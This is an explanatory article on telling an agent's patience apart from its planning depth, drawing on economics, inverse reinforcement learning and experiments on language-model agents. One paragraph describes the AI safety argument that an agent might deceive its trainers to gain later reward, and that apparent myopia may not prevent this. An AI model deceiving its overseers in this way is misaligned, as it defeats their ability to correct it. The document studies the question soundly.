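# Separating patience from planning competence in agent behavior

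## What patience and planning competence are, and why they look alike

Many decisions are between a smaller benefit now and a larger one later, such as whether to spend or save. Economists call the study of these decisions intertemporal choice, and psychologists call it delay discounting. In the standard experiment, researchers offer people a smaller payoff soon or a larger one after a delay, vary the amounts and dates, and infer from the answers how patient each person is. They now run versions of it on language-model agents, programs in which a large language model picks each action in a multi-step task.

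*Patience* is how much weight an agent's preferences give to later payoffs relative to earlier ones. *Planning competence* is the ability to work out which action now leads to the best result later, given an objective. An agent can have either without the other, so taking a smaller payoff now over a larger one later doesn't by itself show that the agent is impatient. It may care fully about later payoffs but have failed to work out that waiting would bring a larger one.

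### Putting a number on patience

Patience usually enters the mathematics as a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a payoff's weight once for each step of delay. For an agent with discount factor δ, the present value of R tokens that arrive after D steps is

V = δᴰ × R

A discount factor δ of 1 means no discounting, and at 0 only the present counts. In exponential discounting, which the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937, an agent values a stream of payoffs by adding up u(c₀) + δu(c₁) + δ²u(c₂) and so on, where u(c) is the satisfaction from a period's consumption. Cheung (2024) explains in *Time Preference* that with a constant δ, a preference between two dated rewards does not change merely because time passes. Under hyperbolic discounting it can change, because the agent is more impatient about the near future than about the far future. The agent may prefer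 a larger, later reward when both are far off, then switch to the smaller one as it gets close.

Many authors instead quote a discount *rate* ρ, where δ = 1/(1 + ρ), so a discount factor of 0.8 is a rate of 25% per step. A higher rate means a lower factor, and some writers mix the two up. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a forum post on AI safety, gives its present-only agents a discount rate of zero, which by the usual convention would make them perfectly patient. A discount factor of zero would fit the rest of the post.

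A discount factor can reflect more than patience. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, including uncertainty, and reserve "time preference" for wanting satisfaction now rather than later. Patience belongs with time preference. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, trace discounting to intrinsic impatience, the risk of never collecting the reward, and changes in the unit used to measure the reward, as when inflation changes the value of money. Only the first concerns patience. They also point out that in reinforcement learning, which trains software agents by reward, engineers mostly choose the discount factor for computational convenience. A discount factor of 0.99 in an agent's training code is therefore poor evidence of what the trained agent prefers.

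Earlier economists also explained time preference partly by poor foresight. Frederick and colleagues quote Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who wrote in 1889 of people's "inadequate power to imagine and to abstract", and Arthur Pigou, who wrote in 1920 that "our telescopic faculty is defective". Samuelson's formula then combined all such motives into one rate. He called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that anybody maximizes a sum of this form, but economists adopted the model almost immediately.

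### What experiments record, and what planners see

Experiments measure patience only indirectly, through enacted discounting or stated preference. *Enacted discounting* is the discount factor that would account for an agent's actions in a task, whatever produced them. *Stated preference* is what an agent says or picks when asked directly about sooner and later payoffs. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi et al., 2026) measured stated preference with a 27-item money questionnaire from research on people, and estimated discount rates for language models three to eight times below the human ones. By this measure, the models are more patient than people. But the paper also found that the preference was unstable across contexts, so the questionnaire is not a safe basis for predicting how a model will act in a long task.

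On the planning side, the *horizon* is the number of steps left in a task, and the agent's belief about it may be wrong. *Lookahead depth* is how far ahead, in steps, the agent considers consequences when choosing an action. In the formal version in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent with lookahead depth k simulates what follows from each possible action for at most k steps and picks the action with the best estimated total, which leaves out any payoff after step k.

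Someone who plans only a short way ahead may still care a great deal about what comes later, but it is easy to describe their limited planning as a lack of concern. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulates short-sighted people in two ways. Some have a lower discount factor. Others run only h rounds of the calculation that carries later rewards back to the present decision, so rewards within the cutoff count in full and rewards beyond it count as zero. The paper treats both as discounting, and describes the simulated person with the cutoff as one who "cares equally" about rewards up to that point, although the cutoff limits the person's calculation and not necessarily their concern for later rewards.

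### Ten tokens now, or sixteen later

A small task shows how close the resemblance gets. An agent may take 10 tokens now, or wait D steps and receive R tokens instead. Payment is certain and every token is worth as much as the last. (That second assumption matters. In Cheung's example, somebody may prefer one apple today to two tomorrow partly because a second apple adds less satisfaction than the first.)

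If R is 16 and the agent's discount factor is 0.8, waiting with D = 1 is worth 0.8 × 16 = 12.8 tokens. That is more than 10, so the agent waits. With D = 2, waiting is worth 0.64 × 16 = 10.24 tokens, so the agent still waits. With D = 3, waiting is worth 0.512 × 16 ≈ 8.19 tokens, so the agent takes the 10.

A perfectly patient agent, with a discount factor of 1, may have a lookahead depth of only 2. It values the 16 tokens in full and waits for them when they are one or two steps away (D = 1 or D = 2). When they are three steps away, its lookahead doesn't reach them, so it takes the 10. Another perfectly patient agent has unlimited lookahead but wrongly believes that only two steps remain. It also waits at D = 1 and D = 2, but at D = 3 it takes the 10 because it concludes that the larger payoff would arrive after the end.

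If an agent is told to "get as many tokens as you can each turn" and reads this literally, it takes the 10 at every delay, because waiting brings in no tokens that turn. Its choice matches the others' only at D = 3.

| Agent | D = 1 | D = 2 | D = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.8, plans perfectly | waits (12.8) | waits (10.24) | takes (8.19) |
| Discount factor 1, lookahead depth 2 | waits (16) | waits (16) | takes (0) |
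| Discount factor 1, believes two steps remain | waits (16) | waits (16) | takes (0) |
| Literal reader of "each turn" | takes (0) | takes (0) | takes (0) |

*In brackets: the value the agent puts on waiting, against 10 for taking.*

An experimenter who tried only the three-step delay would see all four agents behave identically. Running all three delays distinguishes the literal reader, but the other three agents still make the same choices. Their enacted discounting is also the same. Any discount factor δ between about 0.79 and 0.85 produces these choices, since 16δ² must exceed 10 and 16δ³ must be below 10. Longer delays would not separate the three, because they would all still take the 10, but a larger later payoff could distinguish the discounter from the other two.

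Tannira and Bettencourt's general rule for such decisions is to wait as long as the reward's growth rate exceeds the discount rate. Slower growth in the reward therefore produces the same choices as faster discounting. An agent that overlooks a payoff has, in effect, underestimated the growth, so it may be impossible to tell from its choices whether it is impatient or plans poorly. Observing more choices of the same kind does not resolve the ambiguity without some assumption about how the agent plans.

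Bad planning can also pass for patience when patience is measured by counting larger-later choices. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models $20,000 in six months or $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. Some prompts also set a deadline of one to five years for the result, which only the six-month option could meet. The model they studied most closely, the small Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, still picked the ten-year option 47–53% of the time, and the order in which the prompt listed the options drove its answers.

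### Why the difference matters

Short-sightedness caused by weak planning should fade as models improve or as developers add scaffolding (code around the model that organizes its work), but short-sightedness caused by a preference for sooner rewards may not. A better planner with a discount factor of 0.8 will still take the 10 tokens at D = 3, and will do so more reliably.

There is decent evidence for the planning half of this. Wang and colleagues had a model answer questions by walking through a graph of linked facts, where some first moves scored well immediately but didn't lead to anything useful. They kept the model (LLaMA 3.1 8B), the agent design and the scoring signal fixed and changed only the planning procedure. The agent often chose these moves when it planned one step at a time, and substantially less often when it simulated a few steps ahead. When they forced a correct first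 move, the gap between procedures closed. The model's weights stayed the same, so a change in its preferences is not a plausible explanation. The deadline test supports the same conclusion across models. Rios-Sialer and colleagues compared 30 models, and only frontier ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and the Claude family chose the deliverable option 95–100% of the time. However, the smaller Claude models owed some of their success to a crude rule that failed at longer deadlines.

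Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, reach a similar prediction from theory. Their agents are perfectly patient but forecast later payoffs with noise that grows with distance, and they sensibly rely on their prior expectations when the forecast is poor. Their choices therefore look like discounting. This "as-if discounting" shrinks with experience and time to think, and disappears with full information about the future. They cite an experiment by Blanchard and Hayden (2015) in which monkeys seemed to discount at 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but the same monkeys showed very little discounting in a foraging task with the same timing. The monkeys' regard for the future is unlikely to have changed between the two tasks.

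Poor planning and impatience call for different remedies. Forecasts, practice, a planning routine or a count of the steps left may help an agent that cannot see the later payoff. Restricting its future choices in advance does not help it, and Gabaix and Laibson's agents don't want such commitments because they have no self-control problem. An agent that sees the payoff but discounts it needs a different objective or preference. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tried to change the preference by adding a vector to Qwen3-4B's internal activations, which raised the odds of a long-term over a short-term completion by a factor of about 3.4. They call the evidence suggestive. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) applies the same family of methods to advice on whether to take some dollars now or more after a stated number of days.

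Some AI safety researchers, however, would like agents to be short-sighted. *Open Problems with Myopia* explains the reasoning: an agent that deceives its trainers gives up reward now for reward later, so an agent that never makes that trade should have no motive to deceive. The post also lists several ways this hope can fail, and stresses that short-sighted training does not guarantee short-sighted thinking. If an agent seems short-sighted only because it cannot plan far ahead, the protection may disappear when the next model plans better.

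### Three claims about an agent that takes the smaller payoff

The weakest claim is that the agent *acts as if* it discounts. This as-if claim concerns only choices, and all three tied agents in the token task satisfy it, but it can be false for other agents. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) fitted models' choices between sooner and later sums of money. If a model discounts, its chance of waiting should rise with the premium and fall with the delay. For most models, including several that reason at length before answering, the fitted pattern was different, so no discount factor summarizes their choices.

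A long task can break the as-if claim in a less obvious way. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, adapted the marshmallow test, in which children may eat one treat now or wait for two. Agents built on eight older or smaller models could claim 1 point at any of 20 steps or wait until the end for 2. They claimed early in 14,025 of 84,540 runs, about one in six (the paper reports 17.6%, slightly more than these counts give). Waiting gets more attractive with every step, because the delay shrinks while the reward stays at 2. An agent with a fixed discount factor that is going to claim early should therefore do so at the start, but only 6.2% did. Most early claims came from agents that had already chosen to wait at least once, which a fixed discount factor cannot explain without some added error or change of mind. Of the agents' written reasons,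 37% cited impulse or craving, 34% weighed costs and benefits, and a few showed a misunderstanding of the rules. Bogdanov and colleagues rightly treat these reasons as text the agents produced, not as a record of what caused the choices.

A stronger claim is that the agent discounts later payoffs *by default*, when left to choose. Testing this requires an open-objective condition, a version of the task that leaves the weighting of sooner and later payoffs to the agent, and nothing else in the prompt should imply a weighting. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) ran a near-identical marshmallow task on one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and found that 24% of agents claimed early. Many of those agents had instructions to play a child or someone who craves sweets. The odds of claiming at a given step were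 66 times higher for a child persona than for an adult one. With both the age and craving instructions removed, nearly every agent waited to the end, so the apparent impatience came largely from the role-play instructions.

The remaining claim is that the agent discounts *even when told not to*. This is the override claim, because it involves a preference overriding an instruction. The natural test is a stated-objective condition, in which the agent is told exactly what to maximize, such as the total number of tokens at the end, with later tokens counting in full. An obedient agent whose default discount factor is 0.8 would then wait at D = 3. The patient agent with a lookahead depth of 2 would still take the 10 tokens, because the instruction does not increase its lookahead depth. Taking tokens early against instructions is therefore, on its face, better evidence of weak planning than of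 strong impatience. The override claim needs separate proof that the agent understood the objective and could plan far enough to meet it. The default claim does not imply the override claim either, because an agent may discount by default but stop when asked.

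## Why choices alone do not fix a discount rate

In the token task, an impatient agent, a shallow planner and an agent with a wrong horizon all made the same choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves more generally that different combinations of preferences and planning can produce the same behavior. The proof is for inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that tries to work out what an agent wants from what it does.

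They split an agent into two parts. A reward function gives a number to every action in every state, and so records what the agent wants. A planner turns the reward function into behavior, and contains all of the agent's skill, bias and error. Together the two produce a policy, the complete rule for what the agent does in each state. With p for the planner, R for the reward function and π for the policy,

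p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that an observer knows an agent's whole policy π and can predict every action. Even then, the observer cannot recover the reward function R from π alone, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. For π, one such planner outputs π whatever reward function it receives.

This scheme can represent patience if the states include the step number, because the reward function can then discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.8, for example, it counts 16 tokens at step 3 as 8.19. Any discount factor is therefore compatible with any pattern of taking and waiting if the planner is unrestricted.

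### Why the simplest explanation need not be the true one

The three tied agents share a policy, which is to wait at D = 1 and D = 2 and take the 10 tokens at D = 3. Armstrong and Mindermann give three "degenerate" pairs of a reward function and a planner that anyone can build from a policy like this. In the first, every reward is zero and the planner produces wait, wait, take regardless. In the second, the reward function gives 1 for each action in the policy and 0 for every other action, and a greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. This planner is fully rational for this reward function, because it collects the maximum reward at every step. The third pair reverses both the reward function and the planner, so the agent gets −1 for each action it takes, and an anti-rational planner always picks the action with the lowest reward.

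The same reversal works on sensible explanations. An agent with a discount factor of 0.8 that plans perfectly will get as many discounted tokens as possible. A second agent with the same discount factor wants as few as possible, but plans so badly that it always gets as many as possible. Both agents make the same choices, so no choice can distinguish them.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not identify the right pair of planner and reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs need only the policy and a few extra lines of code, which puts them among the simplest pairs. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes very little code, so we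 cannot use simplicity to distinguish a preference from its opposite either.

These results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could always design one in which the true pair is short. The further claim that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with facts about people, such as how hard it is to specify exactly how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate or wine. A simple artificial agent might have a true pair as short as the degenerate ones, but simplicity would still not identify it.

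Researchers designing an experiment on patience will not take the degenerate pairs seriously, but they will have trouble choosing between a discount factor of 0.8 with unlimited lookahead and a discount factor of 1 with a lookahead depth of 2. Both explanations are reasonable, and each differs from the ideal agent in one parameter, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer either.

People judge one another's wants and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others probably want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these "normative assumptions" did not come from observation alone. A helper that gets them wrong can serve the agent badly. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show that, whatever a helper does on the agent's behalf, some reward function that fits the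 evidence would make the helper's shortfall at least half of the worst possible shortfall.

### Varying the environment helps if the agent is optimal

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) reach a much more hopeful conclusion. They let the observer choose a series of environments and watch the agent in each.

Some ambiguity survives this, but most of it is harmless. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same behavior in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so they differ only in units. The observer also cannot rule out an agent that values everything equally, because any behavior is optimal for it. The remaining ambiguity arises when the same behavior is optimal under two different reward functions in the environment the observer picked. More experiments help because each observed policy eliminates the reward functions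 under which it would not have been optimal, and a well-chosen next environment eliminates more. If the observer can freely decide where each action leads, a small, logarithmic number of experiments recovers the reward function as fully as possible.

Amin and Singh can do this because they assume that the agent behaves optimally in every environment, which fixes the planner and leaves only the reward function unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann leave both unknown, so extra environments need not help. An observer can treat the whole collection as one large environment with one large policy, and the theorem still applies.

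Amin and Singh's method also doesn't measure patience as it stands, because it gives the observer the discount factor as part of the description of the environment. But an experimenter can use its logic by assuming that every token is worth the same to the agent, that the agent plans perfectly and that its discount factor is constant. Under those assumptions, the earlier range of about 0.79 to 0.85 measures the agent's patience. Offering 18 tokens at D = 3 roughly halves that range, because an agent that waits must have a factor above 0.82 and an agent that takes the 10 must have one below it.

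Now suppose the agent is the patient one with a lookahead depth of 2. It takes the 10 tokens whether the alternative at D = 3 is 18 tokens or 1,000. Refusing 1,000 tokens implies a discount factor below 0.22, but the same agent waited two steps for 16 tokens, which implies a factor above 0.79. The experimenter can conclude that at least one assumption is false but can't tell which. The agent may not see the third step, or it may see it and care very little about anything that far away.

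### The discount factor in econometric models

Economists face the same problem when they study records of people's and firms' choices, and they usually can't redesign the environment. Their standard tool is the dynamic discrete choice model. In each period, an agent picks one of several options, receives a payoff and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the option it picked. The payoff has a systematic part and a random part that the researcher can't see. The agent picks the option that maximizes its current payoff plus δ times expected future value.

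Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, restate a result from Magnac and Thesmar (2002). Once the researcher sets the payoff of one reference option to zero, every discount factor from 0 up to but not including 1 has exactly one set of payoffs that reproduces the observed choices. The researcher infers the difference in total value between options from how often the agent picks each one. They then assume a discount factor δ, calculate the discounted future part of that difference, and attribute the rest to current payoffs. A different δ gives different current payoffs but predicts the same choices. If waiting one step for 16 tokens has a total value of 12.8 to an agent, its discount factor may be 0.8, or it may be 0.5 and the agent gets 4.8 tokens' worth of satisfaction from the waiting itself.

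Researchers therefore tend to assume a discount factor. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, note that most studies fix it between 0.9 and 0.99, while those that estimate it often find lower values.

To estimate a discount rate from choices, a researcher needs to compare two situations with the same current payoff but different future payoffs. Abbring and Daljord formalize this requirement as an assumption called an exclusion restriction. One of their examples comes from American prescription-drug insurance. In the data that Finkelstein and colleagues (2015) studied, patients paid 25% of further costs while their spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and then 100% up to $5,726. A given drug presumably does a patient as much good at $1,000 of spending as at $2,400, and the patient pays the same share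 of its price. But the patient at $2,400 is about to lose the subsidy. If patients near the threshold cut back before they reach it, they must be giving some weight to later costs.

Write L₁ and L₂ for the log odds of choosing an option over the reference option in the two situations (the log odds are the natural logarithm of one probability divided by the other). Write G for the extra future value that the option brings, as seen from the next period. Because the current payoffs are equal, they cancel, and

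L₁ − L₂ = δ × [G₁(δ) − G₂(δ)]

The researcher observes the left side and can calculate the right side for any trial value of δ.

More than one value of δ can explain the same choices, because future value itself depends on δ when the future contains its own sooner and later payoffs. Suppose that choosing the option in the first situation rather than the second brings 10 more tokens after one step and 10 fewer after two. The difference is worth 10δ − 10δ², which is 1.6 tokens at both δ = 0.2 and δ = 0.8. The agent with δ = 0.8 values the gain more, but it also gives more weight to the later loss, which offsets most of the gain. In a constructed data set with three states, Abbring and Daljord find that δ = 0.34 and δ = 0.95 explain the same choices equally well.

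In general, an exclusion restriction narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values if the researcher leaves out values very close to 1. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, a 2020 manuscript by Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov that became public in 2025, removes that condition and shows that there are at most as many values as states. An earlier restriction from Magnac and Thesmar gives a single value, but it requires two situations to match in a contrived quantity that mixes current payoffs with discounted future ones. Abbring and Daljord argue that researchers can rarely defend this restriction.

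A second exclusion restriction often helps. In another constructed example, one restriction allows discount factors of 0.17 and 0.90 and the other allows 0.07 and 0.90, so only 0.90 satisfies both. But with a little sampling error in the choices, any value from 0.10 to 0.28 or from 0.79 to 0.91 is possible, so the same data fit both a very impatient agent and a fairly patient one.

The equation typically has only one solution if one option ends or resets the task. John Rust's model of a manager who replaces bus engines is an example, because a new engine resets the mileage to zero. The researcher must still find two mileages at which running the bus costs the same, and Abbring and Daljord admit that this may be questionable.

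### Present bias and weaker assumptions about payoffs

An agent may also favor the present over all later times. In quasi-hyperbolic discounting, it multiplies every future payoff by an additional factor β, so a payoff D steps away has weight βδᴰ. Abbring and colleagues show that two exclusion restrictions usually leave a finite number of (β, δ) pairs. This result requires at least three periods of data, because with two periods only the product βδ affects the choices. In the token task, an agent with β = 0.8 and δ = 1 and an agent with β = 1 and δ = 0.8 both value 16 tokens one step away at 12.8. When the tokens are three steps away, the first agent still values them at 12.8 and waits, while the second values them at about 8.2 and takes the 10 tokens instead.

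Even with enough periods, researchers can estimate the product of β and δ precisely but each factor only poorly. They could instead look for direct signs of present bias, such as preference reversals or a willingness to restrict one's own future choices. An experimenter who offers only one-step delays shouldn't report β and δ separately.

Hao and colleagues relax the assumptions about payoffs. They use properties that economic theory suggests, such as a crop's payoff rising with its market profitability, and don't need two payoffs to be exactly equal or one option's payoff to be set to zero. An assumption of this kind may give only a range for the discount factor, such as 0.681 to 0.848 for a group of farmers in Story County, Iowa, who planted corn after corn about 40% of the time. An experimenter who doubts that 20 tokens are worth exactly twice as much as 10 might also settle for a range,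 and assume only that more tokens are never worse.

None of this work drops the assumption that the agent plans well. The agents in Abbring and colleagues' model correctly foresee how present-biased they will be later. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Tsubota, 2022) obtains single values for β and δ in a task with a fixed end, but assumes that payoffs stay the same over time and that the agent's expectations are correct. Tsubota contrasts this with the approach of An and colleagues (2021), who allow mistaken beliefs about what will happen next and estimate them, but take the discounting as given.

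### An exclusion restriction in the token task

An experimenter can create an exclusion restriction in the token task by keeping the delay at three steps and raising the later payment from 16 to 20 tokens. The immediate payoffs are still 10 tokens for taking and none for waiting, so only the later payoff differs. If the agent finds waiting tedious, the tedium is the same in both versions and cancels when the two are compared. It would not cancel if the experimenter compared a two-step delay with a three-step one.

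Agents don't always give the same answer twice, so suppose that the log odds of waiting rise by 0.5 for each token by which an agent values waiting above taking the immediate payment. The experimenter can check this figure by adding one token to the immediate payment, which should lower the log odds by 0.5. Adding one token to a payment three steps away raises them by 0.5 × δ³. Dividing the size of the second effect by the size of the first gives δ³.

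| Agent | Waits for 16 | Waits for 20 | Inferred discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.8, plans perfectly | 29% | 53% | 0.8 |
| Discount factor 1, plans perfectly | 95% | 99% | 1 |
| Discount factor 0, plans perfectly | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0 |
| Discount factor 1, lookahead depth 2 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0 |
| Discount factor 1, believes two steps remain | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0 |

*Calculated for a three-step delay, with 10 tokens for taking.*

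The method recovers the discount factor of all three agents that plan perfectly, but it assigns a factor of 0 to two agents whose true factor is 1. These two agents value later tokens in full but never include the extra 4 tokens when they compare options, so the extra tokens don't affect their choices.

Reading a missing response as impatience is correct within the econometric model. Abbring and Daljord write that, under their conditions, "only myopic preferences can explain a lack of choice response", where myopic means a discount factor of 0. They note one exception, when the future differences cancel at some higher factor. The statement holds because their agents have rational expectations and choose optimally, which rules out other reasons for ignoring a change in the future. Reading impatience into the insurance example relies on the same assumptions. A patient who keeps buying at the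 usual rate near $2,510 may not care about December's bills, but may equally never have added up the year's spending or may not know that the threshold exists.

Repeating the test at D = 2 would yield an estimated discount factor of 1 for the depth-2 planner and again 0 for the truly impatient agent. This would be useful but inconclusive evidence of a planning limit, since an agent could give full weight to payoffs in the first two steps and none to payoffs in the third. To reject that explanation, an experimenter needs to argue that such a preference is implausible or show that the choice changes when the agent receives a forecast of the later payoff.

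### Supplying the missing assumptions

An experimenter can write two situations with equal current payoffs, while an economist working from insurance records has to hope the data contain them. The experimenter can also tell the agent the delay, the number of steps left and that payment is certain, and can instruct it what to maximize. Each of these replaces an assumption in the econometric models.

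A prompt can't guarantee the assumptions needed to infer a discount rate from choices. It may fix the number of tokens, but a language model may not value the twentieth token as much as the first, or value tokens more than finishing the conversation quickly. Telling the agent that three steps remain doesn't ensure that it uses this information. An instruction to maximize the total fixes the objective only if the agent understands and follows it. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to responses to instructions, because those responses are part of the policy. An agent that takes the 10 tokens after being told to maximize the total may have planned badly or disobeyed the instruction.

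The assumed distribution of the random part of the choice also needs justification. The calculation in the table assumed that log odds rise steadily with value. Abbring and Daljord cite work by Norets and Tang showing that if researchers assume almost nothing about this distribution, every discount factor between 0 and 1 remains possible.

Choice data can sometimes show that an assumption is wrong. Abbring and Daljord give examples in which no discount factor in the permitted range satisfies the exclusion restriction, so a researcher would have to reject the restriction. But a false restriction may also produce a discount factor that is plausible but wrong, and the researcher can't detect that error from the choices. The restriction therefore has to be defended on other grounds.

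One workable design estimates the agent's planning ability first and then its discount factor. The experimenter states an objective and, given good evidence that the agent accepts it, uses the agent's errors to measure how well it plans. The experimenter then assumes that the agent plans equally well when the objective is left open, and attributes the remaining short-sightedness to its discount factor. That assumption is especially doubtful for language models, which may write out a long calculation when the instructions mention a total and answer in one line when they don't. The experimenter would then mistake the model's weaker planning in the open-objective condition for impatience, even though it valued later rewards just as much as before.

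## Testing for weak lookahead

A patient agent that looks only two steps ahead and an agent that discounts at 0.8 per step will both take 10 tokens now over 16 tokens three steps away. An experimenter can tell them apart by changing something that affects only one of them. Raising the later payoff changes the discounter's choice but not the weak planner's, because the weak planner never sees that payoff. Adding decisions along the way hinders the weak planner but not an agent that discounts by the day. Showing where each action leads helps the weak planner but not the discounter, which already has that information.

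Tests for weak lookahead need a task in which the agent has to look ahead to find the larger payoff. For example, the agent could start in a room with 10 tokens, where it can either take them and end the task or walk through two empty rooms to a third that holds 16 tokens. The prompt lists what each room contains and which room comes next, so the agent finds the 16 tokens only if it follows the list three rooms ahead. A prompt that offers "10 tokens now or 16 after three steps" doesn't require lookahead, because it states the payoff of each choice.

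### Raising the later payoff

With 16 tokens in the third room, the agent with a discount factor of 0.8 and the patient agent with a lookahead depth of 2 both take the 10. If the third room holds 20 tokens, waiting is worth 0.512 × 20 = 10.24 to the discounting agent, so it walks on. The patient agent takes the 10 however many tokens the third room holds.

A single increase may be too small, because a more impatient agent needs a larger payoff before it switches.

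| Agent | D = 1 | D = 2 | D = 3 | D = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.8, plans perfectly | 12.5 | 15.6 | 19.5 | 24.4 |
| Discount factor 0.5, plans perfectly | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| Discount factor 1, lookahead depth 2 | 10 | 10 | never | never |

*The later payoff above which each agent waits, against 10 tokens for taking.*

A good design pairs a small premium at a short delay with a huge one at a longer delay, such as 11 tokens after two steps and 10,000 after three. No constant discount factor can explain why an agent would wait for the first but refuse to wait for the second.

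A real agent's lookahead probably doesn't stop so sharply. Suppose an agent reads as far as the third room in three runs out of ten. Once the payoff is attractive, its rate of waiting rises to about 30% and stays there even if the experimenter adds more tokens, whereas a discounter's rate keeps climbing toward 100%. A plateau well below 100% is therefore evidence against simple discounting, but it doesn't prove weak lookahead, because an agent may also ignore a large payoff if it is wrong about the number of steps or doubts that anyone will pay.

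Wang and colleagues prove how much an agent can lose this way. In a task of H steps, an agent with lookahead depth k can miss at least

⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋ × the largest single payoff

where the brackets mean rounding down. With ten steps and a depth of 2, that is three of the largest payoffs. The proof puts each payoff one step beyond the agent's reach, so that both options look equally worthless and a misleading first impression decides between them. Doubling the payoffs doubles the loss without changing a single choice.

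This is a worst case, and the loss is smaller in many tasks. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, study features of the rewards and of the transitions between states that limit the loss from a short planning horizon. An experimenter can't detect shallow planning in a task where it loses almost no reward, so they should first calculate how an agent of each planning depth would behave.

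### Changing the number of decisions

In the rooms task, each step is both a unit of delay and a decision. The experimenter can separate the two by fixing the delay at three days and varying how often the agent must decide. In one version, the agent decides only once, and if it leaves the 10 tokens, 16 arrive three days later. In the other, it must choose a door each day.

An agent that discounts at 0.8 per day values the 16 tokens at 8.19 in both versions, so it takes the 10 tokens both times. The patient agent with a lookahead depth of 2 waits for the 16 when getting them takes one decision, but takes the 10 when it takes three. A change in behavior between the two versions is therefore evidence against daily discounting.

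An agent might instead discount a payoff for each decision required to reach it. It would value the 16 tokens at 12.8 after one decision and at 8.19 after three, so it would make the same choices as the weak planner. Raising the payoff to 20 tokens distinguishes the two again, because the discounter then waits even when three decisions are required. It is therefore better to cross the two tests than to run either alone.

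The experimenter can also keep the single decision and lengthen the delay from three days to thirty. This should make an agent that discounts by the day less willing to wait, but should not affect the patient planner. For a language model, though, the delay is usually only stated in the prompt, and the next message arrives seconds later in either version, so the comparison measures how the model responds to a stated delay.

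Extra decisions also create more chances to slip. An agent that randomly slips and picks the wrong door 5% of the time gets through three decisions without error in 86% of runs, but twelve in only 54%. An evaluator who counts how many runs reach the payoff would mistake these slips for poor lookahead. The first decision is a cleaner measure because every agent faces it once, in the same situation.

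### How far current models look ahead

An experimenter needs a rough idea of the agent's depth to choose the number of decisions. In an early measure, from *Non-Myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2024) took the probability a model assigns to the most probable complete answer they could find, and subtracted the probability of the answer it gives when it picks the most probable continuation at each point. They called the difference the myopic gap and counted an answer as myopic if the gap exceeded 0.01. About 60% of Llama 3 8B's answers to two sets of math problems were myopic, but so were 57% of its correct answers on the easier set, GSM8K. The measure is mainly of historical interest here, because the gap shows that the model missed a more probable text, which doesn't necessarily earn more.

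*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) counted planning steps directly, using simple graph problems that each required an exact number of steps. Without writing out any reasoning, fine-tuned open-weight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, and GPT-4o, managed four or five steps. GPT-5.4, given a few examples in the prompt, reached seven. Larger models handled more branches at each point but gained much less in depth. Models trained to write out the search, including the backtracking, solved problems of twenty steps, the longest in the study, after only 20 training updates.

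*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) instead used a predictor to guess the coming steps of a written solution from the model's internal activations. The right continuation was among the predictor's top five guesses more than half the time for the next two steps, but not for later ones. The model might still hold information about those later steps in a form the predictor missed.

A three-room corridor is therefore unlikely to be difficult for a recent model, particularly one that can reason in writing before it acts. The experimenter needs longer corridors and must keep the amount of written reasoning allowed constant, or the same model may appear to plan further ahead in one condition than in another.

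A long written search doesn't show how far ahead consequences affect an agent's choice. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in four-in-a-row, a two-player game on a 4 × 9 board. They had 27 models play one another and analyzed 9,696 turns from the 14 models whose full reasoning they could read. They used GPT-5 to turn the reasoning for each turn into a tree of the moves and replies the model had considered. The trees' average maximum depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 moves across models, counting both players' moves. Earlier research put human players at 4 to 6, but the figures aren't strictly comparable because researchers inferred the human depths from people's moves, not from written reasoning.

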